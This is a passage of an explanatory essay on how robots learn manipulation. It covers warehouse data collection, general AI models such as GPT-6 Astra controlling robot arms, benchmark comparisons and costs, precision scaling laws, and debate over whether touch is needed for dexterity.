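The last source is robots that record data while doing paid work. Goldberg's preferred example is Ambi Robotics, a company he co-founded, whose machines sort packages in warehouses. Over four years they collected 22 years of data from more than 100 million packages, or about seven seconds per package. The machines combine trained networks with conventional engineering, and people help when the machines drop something, which happens a few times an hour. Because customers pay for the sorting, the recordings cost the company very little extra. Ambi used them to develop a second machine that stacks packages.

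Robots at work also show why hours are a poor measure of experience. If the world's five million industrial robots ran 16 hours a day and saved everything, they would record 877 million hours in 11 days. Hardly anyone would want the recordings, because most would show the same welds and lifts over and over. Figure's humanoid at a BMW plant had a similarly narrow job. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, it moved more than 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly one every 50 seconds.

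Robots would collect varied experience if they did varied work, but they can't get that work until they are fairly capable. Deepak Pathak, who runs the robotics company Skild, told Understanding AI that this is a chicken-and-egg problem. Goldberg's solution is to start with jobs such as sorting, where the objects vary but the task and surroundings don't, then expand into neighbouring skills. The plan makes business sense, though it resembles Moravec's expectation that robot vacuum cleaners would pay for the development of robot household servants. Package sorting at least involves grasping, so its data should be more useful for other kinds of handling than the vacuums' maps of living-room floors were. For cooking or plumbing, the first recordings will probably have to come from people.

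## General AI models as robot controllers

Robots can learn to move from simulators, working robots and recordings of people. In September 2026, researchers discovered that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, a new general AI model, could control robot arms without further training. General AI models are large networks that handle text and images and weren't built specifically for robots. GPT-6 Astra takes pictures from the robot's cameras and outputs the coordinates where the gripper should go next. If this works well enough, companies could stop filming people doing tasks such as folding towels and instead connect their robots to the next, larger general model.

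### From choosing skills to placing the gripper

Language models were giving robots instructions before ChatGPT existed. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) begins its history with SayCan, a Google system from April 2022. To clean up a spill, SayCan's language model would list steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill, and it could distinguish a rag from a poor substitute such as a placemat. But separate software had to turn each step into movements, which proved to be the harder part.

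In 2023, Google researchers created RT-2, the first VLA, by training a vision-language model further on 130,000 robot demonstrations until it produced gripper positions. The largest version had 55 billion parameters, ran on four AI chips outside the robot, and produced only one to three commands a second. Many later VLAs use much smaller language models, some with 2 billion parameters.

General models without robot training were still poor at controlling robots in the summer of 2026. Anthropic's *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026) tested several companies' models on simulated kitchen tasks such as putting a plate on a stove. The models finished between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks, although newer ones were better at reaching and grasping. They did far better when they supervised a VLA, but the pair usually did worse than the VLA alone, because the supervisor overruled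 good movements as well as bad ones. The strongest models helped only on tasks that the VLA couldn't do by itself.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents it as a model for using computers, with examples from game development and electrical engineering. Its skill at three-dimensional modelling made people wonder whether it could control robots. A week later, an OpenAI employee connected it to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

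The researchers who have tested Astra since then did not train it on robots, but they can't know everything OpenAI trained it on. If OpenAI bought as much robot data as Nomura estimates, some of it may have gone into Astra. In that case, Astra's success would be evidence for collecting more recordings, not for doing without them.

### Direct and hybrid control

In direct control, the general model chooses every position of the gripper, and no other trained policy takes part. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, used a typical version with two simulated arms:

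1. The model receives three camera pictures, the positions of the joints and grippers, the instruction, and a written record of what it has done so far.
2. It reasons in text, then names a target for one or both grippers, giving the position, the angle and how far to open. It can also give up.
3. Ordinary software rejects impossible targets, works out the joint angles for the others and moves the arms.
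4. The model receives new pictures and a measurement of how far each gripper ended up from its target.

Each attempt could use up to 100 of these cycles. The software had no ready-made command for picking something up, because that would have solved part of the task for the model.

Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, had the model ask for changes instead of fixed targets. If the gripper is at position p with orientation q, and the model asks for a shift Δp and a rotation Δq, the new target is

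p′ = p + Δp and q′ = Δq ⊗ q,

where ⊗ combines the two rotations. The software then finds joint angles that put the gripper there, a calculation called inverse kinematics.

Leaving this calculation to software helps a great deal. Suppose an arm has two 30-centimetre segments. Moving the hand 5 centimetres straight away from the shoulder opens the elbow by about 14 degrees if the hand starts 42 centimetres away, but by 20 degrees if it starts 50 centimetres away. With the software, the model only has to specify "5 centimetres forward", which is much closer than joint angles to how people write about movement. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), a report by a joint research team, found that Astra does worse when it has to set the joint angles itself.

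In hybrid control, a smaller trained policy proposes movements and the general model reviews them. *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (Galbot Team, 2026) paired Astra with the VLA π0.5, which proposed 50 small steps at a time. Astra either approved the first 1 to 15 steps or replaced them with a correction of up to five steps. In 50 attempts at two-armed tasks, π0.5 supplied about 86% of the steps the robot carried out, and Astra supplied the rest. For humanoids, the smaller policy is usually a controller that keeps the robot balanced while Astra decides where it should go.

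### Better at meaning than at movement

The largest of the early tests used RoboDojo, the simulated two-armed suite on which the best specialised policy had succeeded about 19% of the time. Zhang and colleagues ran Astra under direct control 50 times on each of the 42 tasks. It succeeded in 22.5% of attempts, more than any of the 40 policies on the public leaderboard. With the same interface, OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% and the Chinese model DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, so the interface alone can't explain Astra's result.

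Astra's lead was small. The comparison slightly favoured it because, unlike the other policies, it received a written description of each task and its scoring stages.

| Kind of RoboDojo task | Astra, direct control | DM0.5, the best specialised policy |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Generalisation | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Long tasks | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

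When the robot had to arrange digits to make the largest number, Astra succeeded in 60% of attempts and the best specialised policy in 5%. When it had to build a tower, Astra succeeded in 2% and the best specialised policy in 79%. In one attempt, the arm knocked the tower over while reaching for the next block. In a Mahjong task, Astra could identify the right tile but never completed the move, which one VLA did 90% of the time. By contrast, π0.5 grasped objects well but couldn't tell which one was smallest.

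Zhou and colleagues checked this by designing simulated tasks that are easy to understand but hard to carry out, because they need exact angles or turning and moving at the same time. Astra succeeded in 11.1% of them. On RoboTwin 2.0, a more conventional suite of two-armed tasks, it scored 76.0%, slightly below the improved VLA described earlier, which had 50 demonstrations of each task, though the test conditions may have differed.

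Combining Astra's ability to interpret tasks with π0.5's ability to control movement improves results on some tasks. The Galbot Team tested ten RoboDojo tasks, five times each. Astra succeeded in 26% of attempts when it controlled the robot directly and in 48% when combined with π0.5. In published results, π0.5 alone succeeded in about 16%. The combination helped most with movements that need practice, such as folding clothes, while Astra did better alone at sorting objects into categories.

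Ten tasks from another suite, RoboLab, mostly involved picking up one object and putting it somewhere. On these, direct control succeeded in 98% of attempts, hybrid control in 92% and π0.5 alone in 36%. The gap between direct and hybrid control is only three attempts out of 50, so it could be chance. The likely reason π0.5 didn't help is that it had been trained on the RoboDojo tasks but not the RoboLab ones, so Astra may have spent much of its time correcting bad proposals. A specialised policy seems to help mainly on tasks like those in its training data.

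Nvidia tested Astra on the full RoboLab-120 suite in a study called Astranomy. According to unwire.hk's *OpenAI 解散機械人團隊 GPT-6 Astra 模擬成功率 74.8% 勝專用模型 51%* (2026), Astra succeeded in 66.3% of attempts under direct control and 74.8% as an agent working in one continuous session of Codex, OpenAI's coding software. The best specialised model on the leaderboard scored 51.0%, but Nvidia did not run that model itself. The two it did run, π0.5 and its own Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, scored 28.0% and 36.8%.

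### Why the same suite gives different scores

Astra's published success rates on these two suites range from 22% to 98%.

| Study | Suite and tasks | Conditions | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | RoboDojo, all 42 | direct, no examples | 22% |
| The Galbot Team | RoboDojo, 10 tasks | direct | 26% |
| Zhou and colleagues | RoboDojo | direct | 27% |
| The Galbot Team | RoboDojo, the same 10 | hybrid with π0.5 | 48% |
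| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | RoboDojo | examples and up to ten times the steps | 82% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | RoboLab | no examples, normal steps | 57% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | RoboLab | no examples, up to ten times the steps | 69% |
| Nvidia, as reported by unwire.hk | RoboLab-120 | direct | 66% |
| Nvidia, as reported by unwire.hk | RoboLab-120 | Codex agent | 75% |
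| The Galbot Team | RoboLab, 10 tasks | direct | 98% |

Some of the spread comes from the choice of tasks. The Galbot Team's RoboLab tasks were mostly simple picking and placing, which Astra does best. For RoboDojo, the team deliberately chose mostly tasks that π0.5 did badly on.

Examples can also improve a model's performance. Before testing, the joint research team let Astra study any demonstrations that came with each suite. Astra put together a package of notes, reference pictures, sample movements, small programs and advice on recovering from mistakes. The team then froze the package and started each test in a new session. This is in-context learning, since the model's weights never change. It raised the success rate on four humanoid tasks from 70.8% to 90.8%.

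Zhang and colleagues found no such benefit when they gave Astra a single demonstration, and success fell over 340 matched attempts. This may be because a model given one recording copies a movement that doesn't fit the new layout, while a model that studies many can find what they have in common. Even the full packages helped less as tasks became less like the demonstrations. General models therefore still depend on relevant recordings for some of their best results, although they need far fewer than a VLA does.

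Allowing more steps made an even larger difference. Test suites stop an attempt after a fixed number of steps, but the joint research team also let Astra take up to ten times as many. On RoboDojo, this roughly tripled its success rate to 81.9%, and Astra finished about three quarters of the attempts that the normal limit would have cut off. After a failed grasp, it often changed its approach and tried again. However, the specialised policies' published scores were obtained under the normal limit, so comparing them with Astra's 81.9% would be unfair.

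The software between the model and the robot, which researchers call a harness, can matter as much as any of this. In *Pretraining Knows What, Simulation Teaches How*, Pikus, Saunders and colleagues (2026) gave Astra the same ten tasks on real robot arms through two harnesses, with 30 attempts in each. Astra succeeded 97% of the time in the team's own harness and 37% in one from the testing company Robocurve. The team's harness outlines each object the model specifies and uses depth cameras to measure its position, height and orientation. A success rate therefore describes the whole system, including any measurements engineers supply to the model.

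### On real robots

A robot can retry a task freely in simulation, but on hardware a failed attempt may break the object it is handling. The joint research team tested Astra on eight robot set-ups, including single arms, pairs of arms, hands with fingers, a wheeled robot and a humanoid. Astra picked up and placed rigid objects in 17 of 18 attempts. It succeeded in 9 of 23 attempts at searching for things and failed all 11 attempts at inserting a plug. The team had allowed more steps in simulation, but safety limits and wear on the machines ruled that out on real robots. In Zhou and colleagues' real-robot trials, Astra also handled basic picking and placing reliably, but it succeeded in only 40% of attempts overall and failed some tasks every time.

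Still, hardly any VLA could control so many different bodies without retraining. Astra can read about a robot it has never used. *Robot Manipulation with GPT-6-Astra* (He, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Huawei, measured how much this helps. A simulated two-armed robot on wheels had to cross a lobby and press an elevator button. With only a list of motors, their limits and their current readings, Astra took about 17 minutes. A written description of the body did not make it faster. Files with the exact shape of the body and the positions of its cameras cut the time to about 7 minutes, because Astra could calculate where the arm would end up instead of finding out by trial. Pictures, commands and joint readings from one earlier successful run cut it to about 5 minutes.

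The simulated files and the simulated experience also each halved the time on a real robot in a different lobby. Each condition had only three trials, so the exact savings are uncertain, but every trial with the full record of an earlier success was faster than every trial without one. Astra had produced that success itself, so a robot of this kind could collect some of its own experience while working, without retraining.

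In November, Robocurve tested the newer GPT-6.2 Astra on real robot arms. The company's Y Combinator page describes its business as independent robot testing to replace unverified demonstration videos. One task was to stand three bottles upright. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that with the original controls, the arms succeeded in 5 of 10 attempts and typically took 16.6 minutes. Robocurve then added tools that let the model adjust the speed of movements and send several commands without stopping to think between them. The arms then succeeded in all 10 attempts and typically took 4 minutes. With the tools, Robocurve's overall score for the model rose from 66% to 97%.

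The model and its limit on calls were the same, so the tools helped by getting more movement out of each call. With the original controls, every small movement took a call, and some attempts probably ran out of calls before the last bottle was standing. The improvement came from ordinary engineering, and a coding model can do much of that too. Robocurve developed the tools with OpenAI's Codex.

### Seconds and dollars

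Astra is slow because it writes out its reasoning, one piece of a word after another, before each movement. In Nvidia's direct-control test, a decision took 18.6 seconds on average. When the Galbot Team had Astra guide a simulated humanoid over an obstacle course, 30 seconds of walking needed 250 decisions of about 40 seconds each, or 2 hours and 46 minutes of thinking. The simulator stood still in the meantime, but a real robot would have fallen over during the first decision. (None of the five attempts reached the goal anyway.)

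Slowness also causes mistakes on tasks that don't need quick reactions. The joint research team built a prototype test in which the simulated world keeps changing while the model computes its next movement. By the time Astra had chosen a movement, the pictures used to choose it were sometimes out of date.

| Model and job | Time | AI cost |
|---|---|---|
| Astra, RoboLab, direct control | 18.6 seconds per decision | $1.96 per success |
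| Astra, RoboLab, Codex agent | not stated | $36.40 per success |
| Astra, ten tasks on real arms | 6.6 minutes per task | $4.87 per task |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three bottles, original controls | 16.6 minutes | $164.34 per attempt |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, three bottles, Robocurve's tools | 4 minutes | $12.72 per attempt |

In Nvidia's test, the agent raised the success rate by 8.5 percentage points, but each success cost nearly 19 times as much. Hybrid control can be better and cheaper. On the Galbot Team's ten RoboDojo tasks, hybrid control with π0.5 used about 12 million tokens per attempt, against 23 million for direct control. Nearly all the tokens processed in such work are repeats of earlier input, which cost less. By the joint research team's rule of thumb of $1 per million tokens, an attempt cost about $12 with hybrid control and $23 with direct control.

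At $20 an hour, a person who stands up three bottles in ten seconds costs about six cents. Even with Robocurve's tools, the model cost more than 200 times as much. With the original controls, running the model cost roughly $600 an hour. Moravec made much the same objection to running robots on supercomputers. But Robocurve cut its costs by a factor of 13 without changing the model. Costs could fall a long way without new inventions, though they would have to for most jobs to make economic sense.

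### Using a large model without its reasoning

If most of the delay comes from writing out thoughts, a robot might use a large model's knowledge without having it write anything. *ScaleVLA* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in November with a version of DeepSeek that has 552 billion parameters. The system runs the camera pictures and the instruction once through only the first half of the language network and takes the intermediate results, a list of 5,120 numbers for each piece of picture or text. A much smaller action network turns these into a chunk of movements by flow matching, as in Xiaomi's VLA.

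The large model does not change, and only the smaller part learns from robot demonstrations. Computing a chunk takes 216 milliseconds on four of Nvidia's H200 processors. The large model has 276 times as many parameters as a 2-billion-parameter model, but a chunk takes less than twice as long because the large model uses only a fraction of its parameters for any one input. The robot can also carry out the rest of one chunk while the computer prepares the next.

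Yu and colleagues compared models of several sizes with the same action network and demonstrations. On one suite of simulated tasks, the large model with 10 demonstrations per task succeeded 87.8% of the time, slightly better than a 2-billion-parameter model with 50. When they changed the objects and surroundings without retraining, the large model scored 45.1% and the best smaller model scored 31.3%.

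Their most surprising result came from a test on real hardware, in which two arms had to plug in a charger. The system succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts with the large model and 4 of 10 with a 2-billion-parameter one. Most of the improvement was in lining up and inserting the plug, the kind of work where Astra failed completely under direct control. The trials are few, and two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about 6% of the time. But if the result holds up, general models encode more about delicate movement than their written output shows.

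It's less clear that size was the cause. On a suite of kitchen tasks, with 30 demonstrations per task, success stayed at 22–26% for models with 2 to 32 billion parameters, then rose to 31% with the 552-billion-parameter model. That model comes from a different company and differs from the smaller ones in design and training, so something other than size could explain the jump. An experiment with several sizes of the same model would be more convincing.

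Pikus and colleagues, at the company Luma AI, took the opposite approach and used a small model. They started from Qwen 3.6, an openly available general model with 27 billion parameters. Through their harness, the model identified the right objects, destination and order in 95% of simulated scenes but completed only 8% of the tasks. About 36% of its movement commands were correct. The software rejected nearly a third as physically impossible, and the rest either used a wrong position or served no purpose, such as moving an empty gripper across the table.

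They therefore trained the model only on movement, using 40 easy simulated tasks such as lifting and stacking. The model first learned from its own successful attempts and then by reinforcement learning. It earned small rewards for getting close to an object, grasping it and lifting it, and a much larger one for finishing the task, because otherwise it would learn to collect only the small ones. After training, 85% of its commands were correct. The researchers used no recordings from real robots and no examples from a stronger model.

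The resulting system, ZAP, did as well as Astra. Each succeeded in 29 of 30 attempts on real arms, and on a two-armed version of RoboLab-120 ZAP scored 74.0% and Astra 72.2%. ZAP took 146 seconds per real task and cost 29 cents, while Astra took 397 seconds and cost $4.87. ZAP also did things it had not been trained to do, such as lowering a test tube into a rack and passing the tube between its hands in mid-air when asked. The researchers tested a VLA for comparison, and it could put a Rubik's cube in a bowl every time but never behind the bowl.

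This is a serious problem for the idea that robots just need larger general models, at least for moving ordinary objects around. The small model already understood these tasks, so more understanding would not have helped much. The result also favors the simple path. The industry's guess of 100 million hours of recordings assumes that robots have to learn movement and understanding together from robot data. ZAP learned to move from simulated practice on only 40 tasks, and its understanding came from text and pictures. But its tasks mostly tolerated small errors, and its harness measured the objects for it. Folding or scrubbing would be harder to learn this way because simulators are worse at modeling cloth and friction.

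### Will specialised robot models survive?

OpenAI closed its first robotics team in October 2020, after its work on the Rubik's Cube hand. VentureBeat's *OpenAI disbands its robotics research team* (2021) reports that co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said machine learning made huge progress wherever there was plenty of data, and that robotics had too little. OpenAI formed a new robotics team in 2024 and worked with Figure until February 2025.

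In November 2026, OpenAI dissolved that team too, this time because it thought the general models were good enough. Infobae's *OpenAI disolvió su equipo de robótica* (2026), citing Fortune, reports that the researchers had expected at the start of the year to build on video generators such as Sora, but changed their minds when Astra and other general models turned out to work on robots directly. The robot researchers joined the main research group, and the hardware and applied teams moved to the product organisation. OpenAI still plans its own humanoid, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, hopes to show in 2027.

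The reorganisation is weak evidence about the technology because OpenAI was also under pressure to save money. Ryan, in *OpenAI Dismantles Standalone Robotics Team as it Bets on Bigger AI Models*, notes that Altman had told employees to give up "side quests" while the company prepared to go public. Infobae puts OpenAI's operating loss in its latest quarter at $10.9 billion. A company in that position could sensibly merge a small team into a large one even if it was unsure about general models.

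Guanya Shi of Carnegie Mellon University sees the move as a sign that OpenAI no longer considers robotics a special problem, but one more use of general intelligence, like coding or legal work. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich in Switzerland, told Williams that a single large model could plausibly become very good at both reasoning and movement. The speed of progress supports this. In July, the best models completed about one in 20 simulated kitchen tasks under direct control. By October, Astra was close to perfect on several test suites from the same family of tasks, although with examples and extra steps.

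Shi still expects robots to need small specialised models that run on board. Astra runs on distant servers, so a robot that relied on it would stop working whenever the connection failed, and couldn't react in time to a sudden push. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, raised the same objections with Williams. They are strong for anything that walks or works near people, but weaker for an arm bolted to a table, which can safely stop and wait.

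Russ Tedrake, who teaches at MIT and now runs Walden Robotics, sees a different advantage for robotics companies. They have robots in factories, and the data those robots record helps them adapt to each job. An AI laboratory without robots at work can't easily get the same data. Pete Florence, a co-founder of Generalist AI, doubts that any current model will clearly dominate robotics in the long run. Both men run companies that would be worse off if specialised models became unnecessary, but ScaleVLA and ZAP partly support their views, since both needed robot training on top of a general model.

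Those two systems also make the dispute look less important. ScaleVLA is a specialised policy built around a general model, and ZAP is a general model with some specialised training. Training for movement will probably continue, whether or not a separate industry of robot models survives. The general model changes how much of the robot's knowledge has to come from that training.

On 25 November, the firm Artificial Analysis released a test of humanoid control that gives some idea of what a better general model can add by itself. Nine models each wrote programs to control the same simulated humanoid in ten household and industrial tasks, after five practice runs per task. A separate controller kept the robot balanced. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 71 out of 100, including partial credit, while GPT-6 Astra, less than three months older, scored 46. Laurente-Ticong reports that all nine models steered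 the robot through a warehouse without disturbing the packages, and that the winner could play a toy piano.

None of them got any laundry into the washing machine, and they placed a total of five dishes in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher. The robot had three-fingered hands, but whenever it managed to put a box on a shelf, it did so by pressing the box between its palms.

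## Contact, touch and precision

The first half of premise 4 is that a method that teaches a robot to pick up a cup will also teach it to thread a needle. The two tasks start to differ when the robot touches something. Most of the successes described so far were closer to picking up a cup. GPT-6 Astra, for example, could pick up and place rigid objects on real robots but could not insert a plug.

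### What happens at contact

An arm moving through air only has to arrive at the right place. Once a finger meets a surface, any remaining error in position turns into force. In the simplest model, the arm behaves like a spring:

F = k(x* − x)

Here x* is the policy's target position, x is where the surface stops the finger, and k is the stiffness of the arm. If k is 10,000 newtons per metre and the target is one millimetre below a tabletop, the finger presses with 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of milk. If k is 500, the same error produces half a newton, about the weight of an egg. Engineers can program the motors to act like a soft spring, which protects fragile things, but a soft arm also gives way when it should be pushing a plug into a socket. The same list of positions can therefore crack an egg on a robot with a stiff arm or fail to close a lid on a robot with a soft one.

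The fingers also block the camera's view of the part of the object they are touching. This is partly why *DeCAL* (2026) and similar projects add touch sensors to many-fingered hands, which *DeCAL* describes as hiding so much from the camera that it is unclear what is touching what. *TouchWorld* (2026) lists slipping, grasp stability, contact force and insertion progress as hard to infer from images.

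Small errors also matter more. Suppose a peg 6 millimetres wide has to go into a hole 6.5 millimetres wide and 10 millimetres deep. The peg's centre must be within 0.25 millimetres of the hole's centre, and when the peg reaches the bottom it can lean by only about 0.5 ÷ 10 = 0.05 radians, or 3 degrees.

How much this matters depends on the movement. Reaching ends before contact and tolerates errors of centimetres. Grasping tolerates smaller errors. An 8-centimetre gripper can be a centimetre off to either side of a 6-centimetre cup, and the closing fingers will often push the cup into the middle. Insertion allows an error of a millimetre or less. Turning an object within the hand is harder in a different way, because some fingers have to let go and move while the others keep hold.

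Over five test suites, Astra succeeded in 73% of attempts at tasks that depended on understanding the instruction and 36% of attempts at tasks that needed precision. In three examples that Zhou and colleagues examined, its estimates of an object's distance were wrong by 1.9 to 3.8 centimetres on average, which is accurate enough to start a reach but not to finish an insertion.

### The price of a millimetre

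*The Curse of Precision* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robots can learn precision like any other skill, given enough demonstrations. In more than 100 training runs, it varied the tolerance and the number of demonstrations. The simulated robots had to put a square peg into a square hole, stack thin blocks, or roll a ball through a target. For the peg, the tolerance P was the clearance between peg and hole, from 4 to 10 millimetres. A script with access to the exact position of every object produced the demonstrations. The policy received images from two cameras, one on the wrist, and the robot's joint positions, but no force measurements.

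At each clearance, failures fell with the number of demonstrations N along a power law:

log(1 − SR) = a log N + b

SR is the success rate, and a and b are fitted constants. Since a is negative, −a is the exponent that earlier sections called α. Cutting failures tenfold takes 10^(1/α) times as many demonstrations. That is about 25 times as many at 10 millimetres, where the exponent was 0.72, and about 180,000 times as many at 4 millimetres, where it was 0.19.

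The table extends the fitted lines to two success rates. (It takes the logarithms to be base 2, the only common base in which the paper's two laws agree with each other.)

| Clearance | Exponent | Demonstrations for 50% success | Demonstrations for 90% success | Extra data to cut failures tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mm | 0.72 | 350 | 3,300 | 25 times |
| 7 mm | 0.58 | 640 | 10,000 | 53 times |
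| 6 mm | 0.49 | 1,400 | 36,000 | 110 times |
| 5 mm | 0.35 | 2,000 | 200,000 | 720 times |
| 4 mm | 0.19 | 5,300 | 25 million | 180,000 times |

Much of this table is extrapolated from training runs that used data sizes such as 200, 500, 1,000 and 2,000 demonstrations. No policy was trained on 25 million. With 2,000 demonstrations, the fitted lines give about 86% success at 10 millimetres and 40% at 4 millimetres, a large difference but a much less dramatic one than the table's biggest multipliers. Those multipliers are also very sensitive to the fit. If the exponent at 4 millimetres were 0.20 instead of 0.19, the multiplier of 180,000 would fall to 100,000.

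The second law describes how the data requirement grows as the task gets tighter, for a fixed success rate:

log N = m / (P − c) + n

The constants m and n depend on the success rate, but c does not. Xu and colleagues call c the limit precision. As P gets close to c, the fraction grows without bound, and so does the number of demonstrations. For 90% success with the peg, m was 28.62, n was 7.42 and c was 2.35 millimetres. At a clearance of 10 millimetres this gives

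log N = 28.62 ÷ 7.65 + 7.42 ≈ 11.2,

or about 2,300 demonstrations, roughly in line with the table. At 3 millimetres it gives 51.5, or about 3 quadrillion. The second law is less secure than the first, because the researchers fitted it to values of N that they had often extrapolated themselves. Its main use is as a warning that an engineer with a robot close to its limit should stop collecting recordings and change something else.

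Several changes had a large effect on the limit. Removing the wrist camera raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, so a 4-millimetre clearance would be almost impossible for a robot without one. Varying only the objects' positions, not their sizes or angles, lowered it to 1.00 millimetre.

The most surprising improvement came from using a less reliable script to generate demonstrations. The original script realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole and succeeded about 98% of the time at 5 millimetres. But it made different movements after similar images, which made it harder to train a policy on its demonstrations. A script that inserted the peg more directly failed about half the time. Xu and colleagues discarded its failures, trained on the rest, and reached a limit of 1.27 millimetres. Careful human operators may cause the same problem when they hesitate during demonstrations.

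The experiments cover only imitation in simulation, and robots that practise by trial and error could improve at a different rate. Still, the results count against the simplest version of premise 4, because gaining the last few millimetres of precision takes a very large number of extra recordings of the same kind, while putting a camera in the right place is much easier. They also show that the difficulty comes partly from variety. Factory arms have long inserted parts with much smaller clearances and no training data, but engineers modelled the arm and fixed the parts in place, whereas a general-purpose robot worker would need that precision in a place nobody has measured.

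### Brooks's case against learning from video

A wrist camera improves the robot's sight, but Rodney Brooks thinks that sight is the wrong sense. Brooks, in *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, an essay from September 2025, argued that companies training humanoids on video would fail however much of it they collected. His argument has five premises:

1. Humanoids make economic sense only if they can handle objects about as well as people do. (The companies building them agree.)
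2. Learning from huge data sets worked for speech, pictures and text because engineers first put the raw signals into a suitable form. Speech systems, for example, cut sound into short frames and split it into frequency bands, using methods from the telephone industry.
3. Nobody has a comparable tradition for touch. People can record and replay sounds and pictures, but not what a fingertip feels.
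4. Human dexterity depends on touch.
5. Video contains none of it, and video was what Figure and Tesla had said they would train on.

Brooks concludes that these companies are collecting the wrong data, and he suspects they are also learning the wrong thing. Their policies react directly to what the robot senses, whereas people seem to follow a plan and use touch to adjust it. He expects the first profitable humanoids with even minimal dexterity to be more than ten years away. Brooks has a stake in this, since his company makes wheeled warehouse robots and investors have asked him why it doesn't make humanoids, but readers can check his argument without trusting him.

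One of the three examples supporting the premise about suitable forms has become weaker. Brooks points out that the networks that transformed image recognition were built to treat a cat in the corner of a picture like a cat in the middle, an idea that came from research on the brains of cats and monkeys. Many newer image networks have much less of this built in and learn it from data instead. Engineering the input clearly helps, but it is hard to know how much of it is necessary.

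### What numb fingers can do

Brooks cites physiology to support the claim that people depend on touch. The hairless skin of a hand contains about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip, and other sensors measure the stretch and tension of muscles. Using this information, people normally grip an object only 10 to 40% harder than they need to keep it from slipping. When a surface is more slippery than it looked, they start to tighten their grip about a tenth of a second after touching it.

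Brooks's evidence includes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles in the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long.

A controlled experiment by Ung, Magnotti and colleagues (2025), *Acute Loss of Tactile Input Leads to General Compensatory Changes*, found much the same. They numbed the thumb and first two fingers of 11 volunteers by injection, then had them move metal pegs in and out of holes. The pegs and holes had the dimensions used in the calculation above, so the clearance was half a millimetre, tighter than any limit that Xu and colleagues measured. Before the injection, the volunteers could feel two points as separate when the points were 3 to 4 millimetres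 apart, but afterwards they couldn't even at 15 millimetres.

All the volunteers still finished the task with a numb hand, but they were much slower, controlled force differently, and watched their hands more closely. When one group placed pegs, their eyes led the hand by about 159 milliseconds before numbing and 73 milliseconds after. The volunteers kept watching the numb hand even when it was empty. Injections of salt water had no such effect, so the needle wasn't the cause.

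Other results are even less favourable to Brooks. In *Temporary Nerve Block at Selected Digits Revealed Hand Motor Deficits*, people with numbed fingers lifted a 665-gram object without dropping it and gripped it about as hard as before. In earlier experiments, people with numbed fingers squeezed too hard when holding lighter objects between two fingers.

Touch makes people faster and more efficient, but skilled people can still do a lot without feeling in their fingertips. A robot with a camera on its wrist can watch its hand constantly, as the numbed volunteers chose to do. However, the volunteers had decades of practice handling pegs and matches with normal touch, and they could still sense force through their muscles and joints. The experiments show that people can use a skill without fingertip sensation, but not that a robot could learn the skill that way.

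### Peanut butter by sight

The most direct evidence on that point came from a challenge set by Brooks's colleague Benjie Holson, who proposed 15 household tasks as an Olympics for humanoids. Brooks cited them in his essay as examples of what robots could not do. Some were meant to require touch or good fingers. IEEE Spectrum's *humanoid robot olympics* describes one gold-medal task in which someone drops a ring of keys into the robot's hand, and the robot has to line up the right key and turn it in a lock without putting the keys down.

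Holson expected the challenges to last for years. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* reports that Physical Intelligence had completed 11 of them within months. The company fine-tuned its latest model on the tasks, according to its December 2025 post. Holson had thought that spreading peanut butter needed force feedback and that turning a sock inside out needed many-fingered hands. In a passage reproduced in *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*, he conceded that he was wrong and that the company had solved these tasks "with pure vision and pincer grippers".

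Sight can sometimes stand in for touch. Peanut butter visibly spreads when a knife presses on it. A gripper whose fingers stop closing early must be holding something, and the gap between them gives its width. The ScaleVLA policy that plugged in a charger, described earlier, also worked from pictures.

But "vision only" usually describes the policy and not the whole robot. In *When Does Touch Matter?* (2026), an experiment on grasping objects in clutter, the controller beneath the policy still receives force readings when they are hidden from the policy, and it still lets the arm yield when the arm hits something. A robot can therefore have useful reflexes that work outside its trained network.

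Holson's tasks are also a small sample, and a count of completed challenges doesn't give a failure rate. They are enough to refute the claim that a robot needs a sense of touch for every task that requires force from a human hand, but they don't show whether it needs one when the contact that determines success is out of sight.

### Adding touch

That case is easier to test because more robots now have touch. Brooks mentions one way to record it, from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT. A person wears a glove with a robot hand fixed about 10 centimetres away, so that moving their fingers moves the robot's. The robot hand records what it touches, and the person feels some of the resistance through the joints. *When Does Touch Matter?* used a motion-capture glove to collect 320 demonstrations with a sensor-covered hand. The hand recorded pressure patterns at four fingertips and estimates of force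 at each finger and the wrist.

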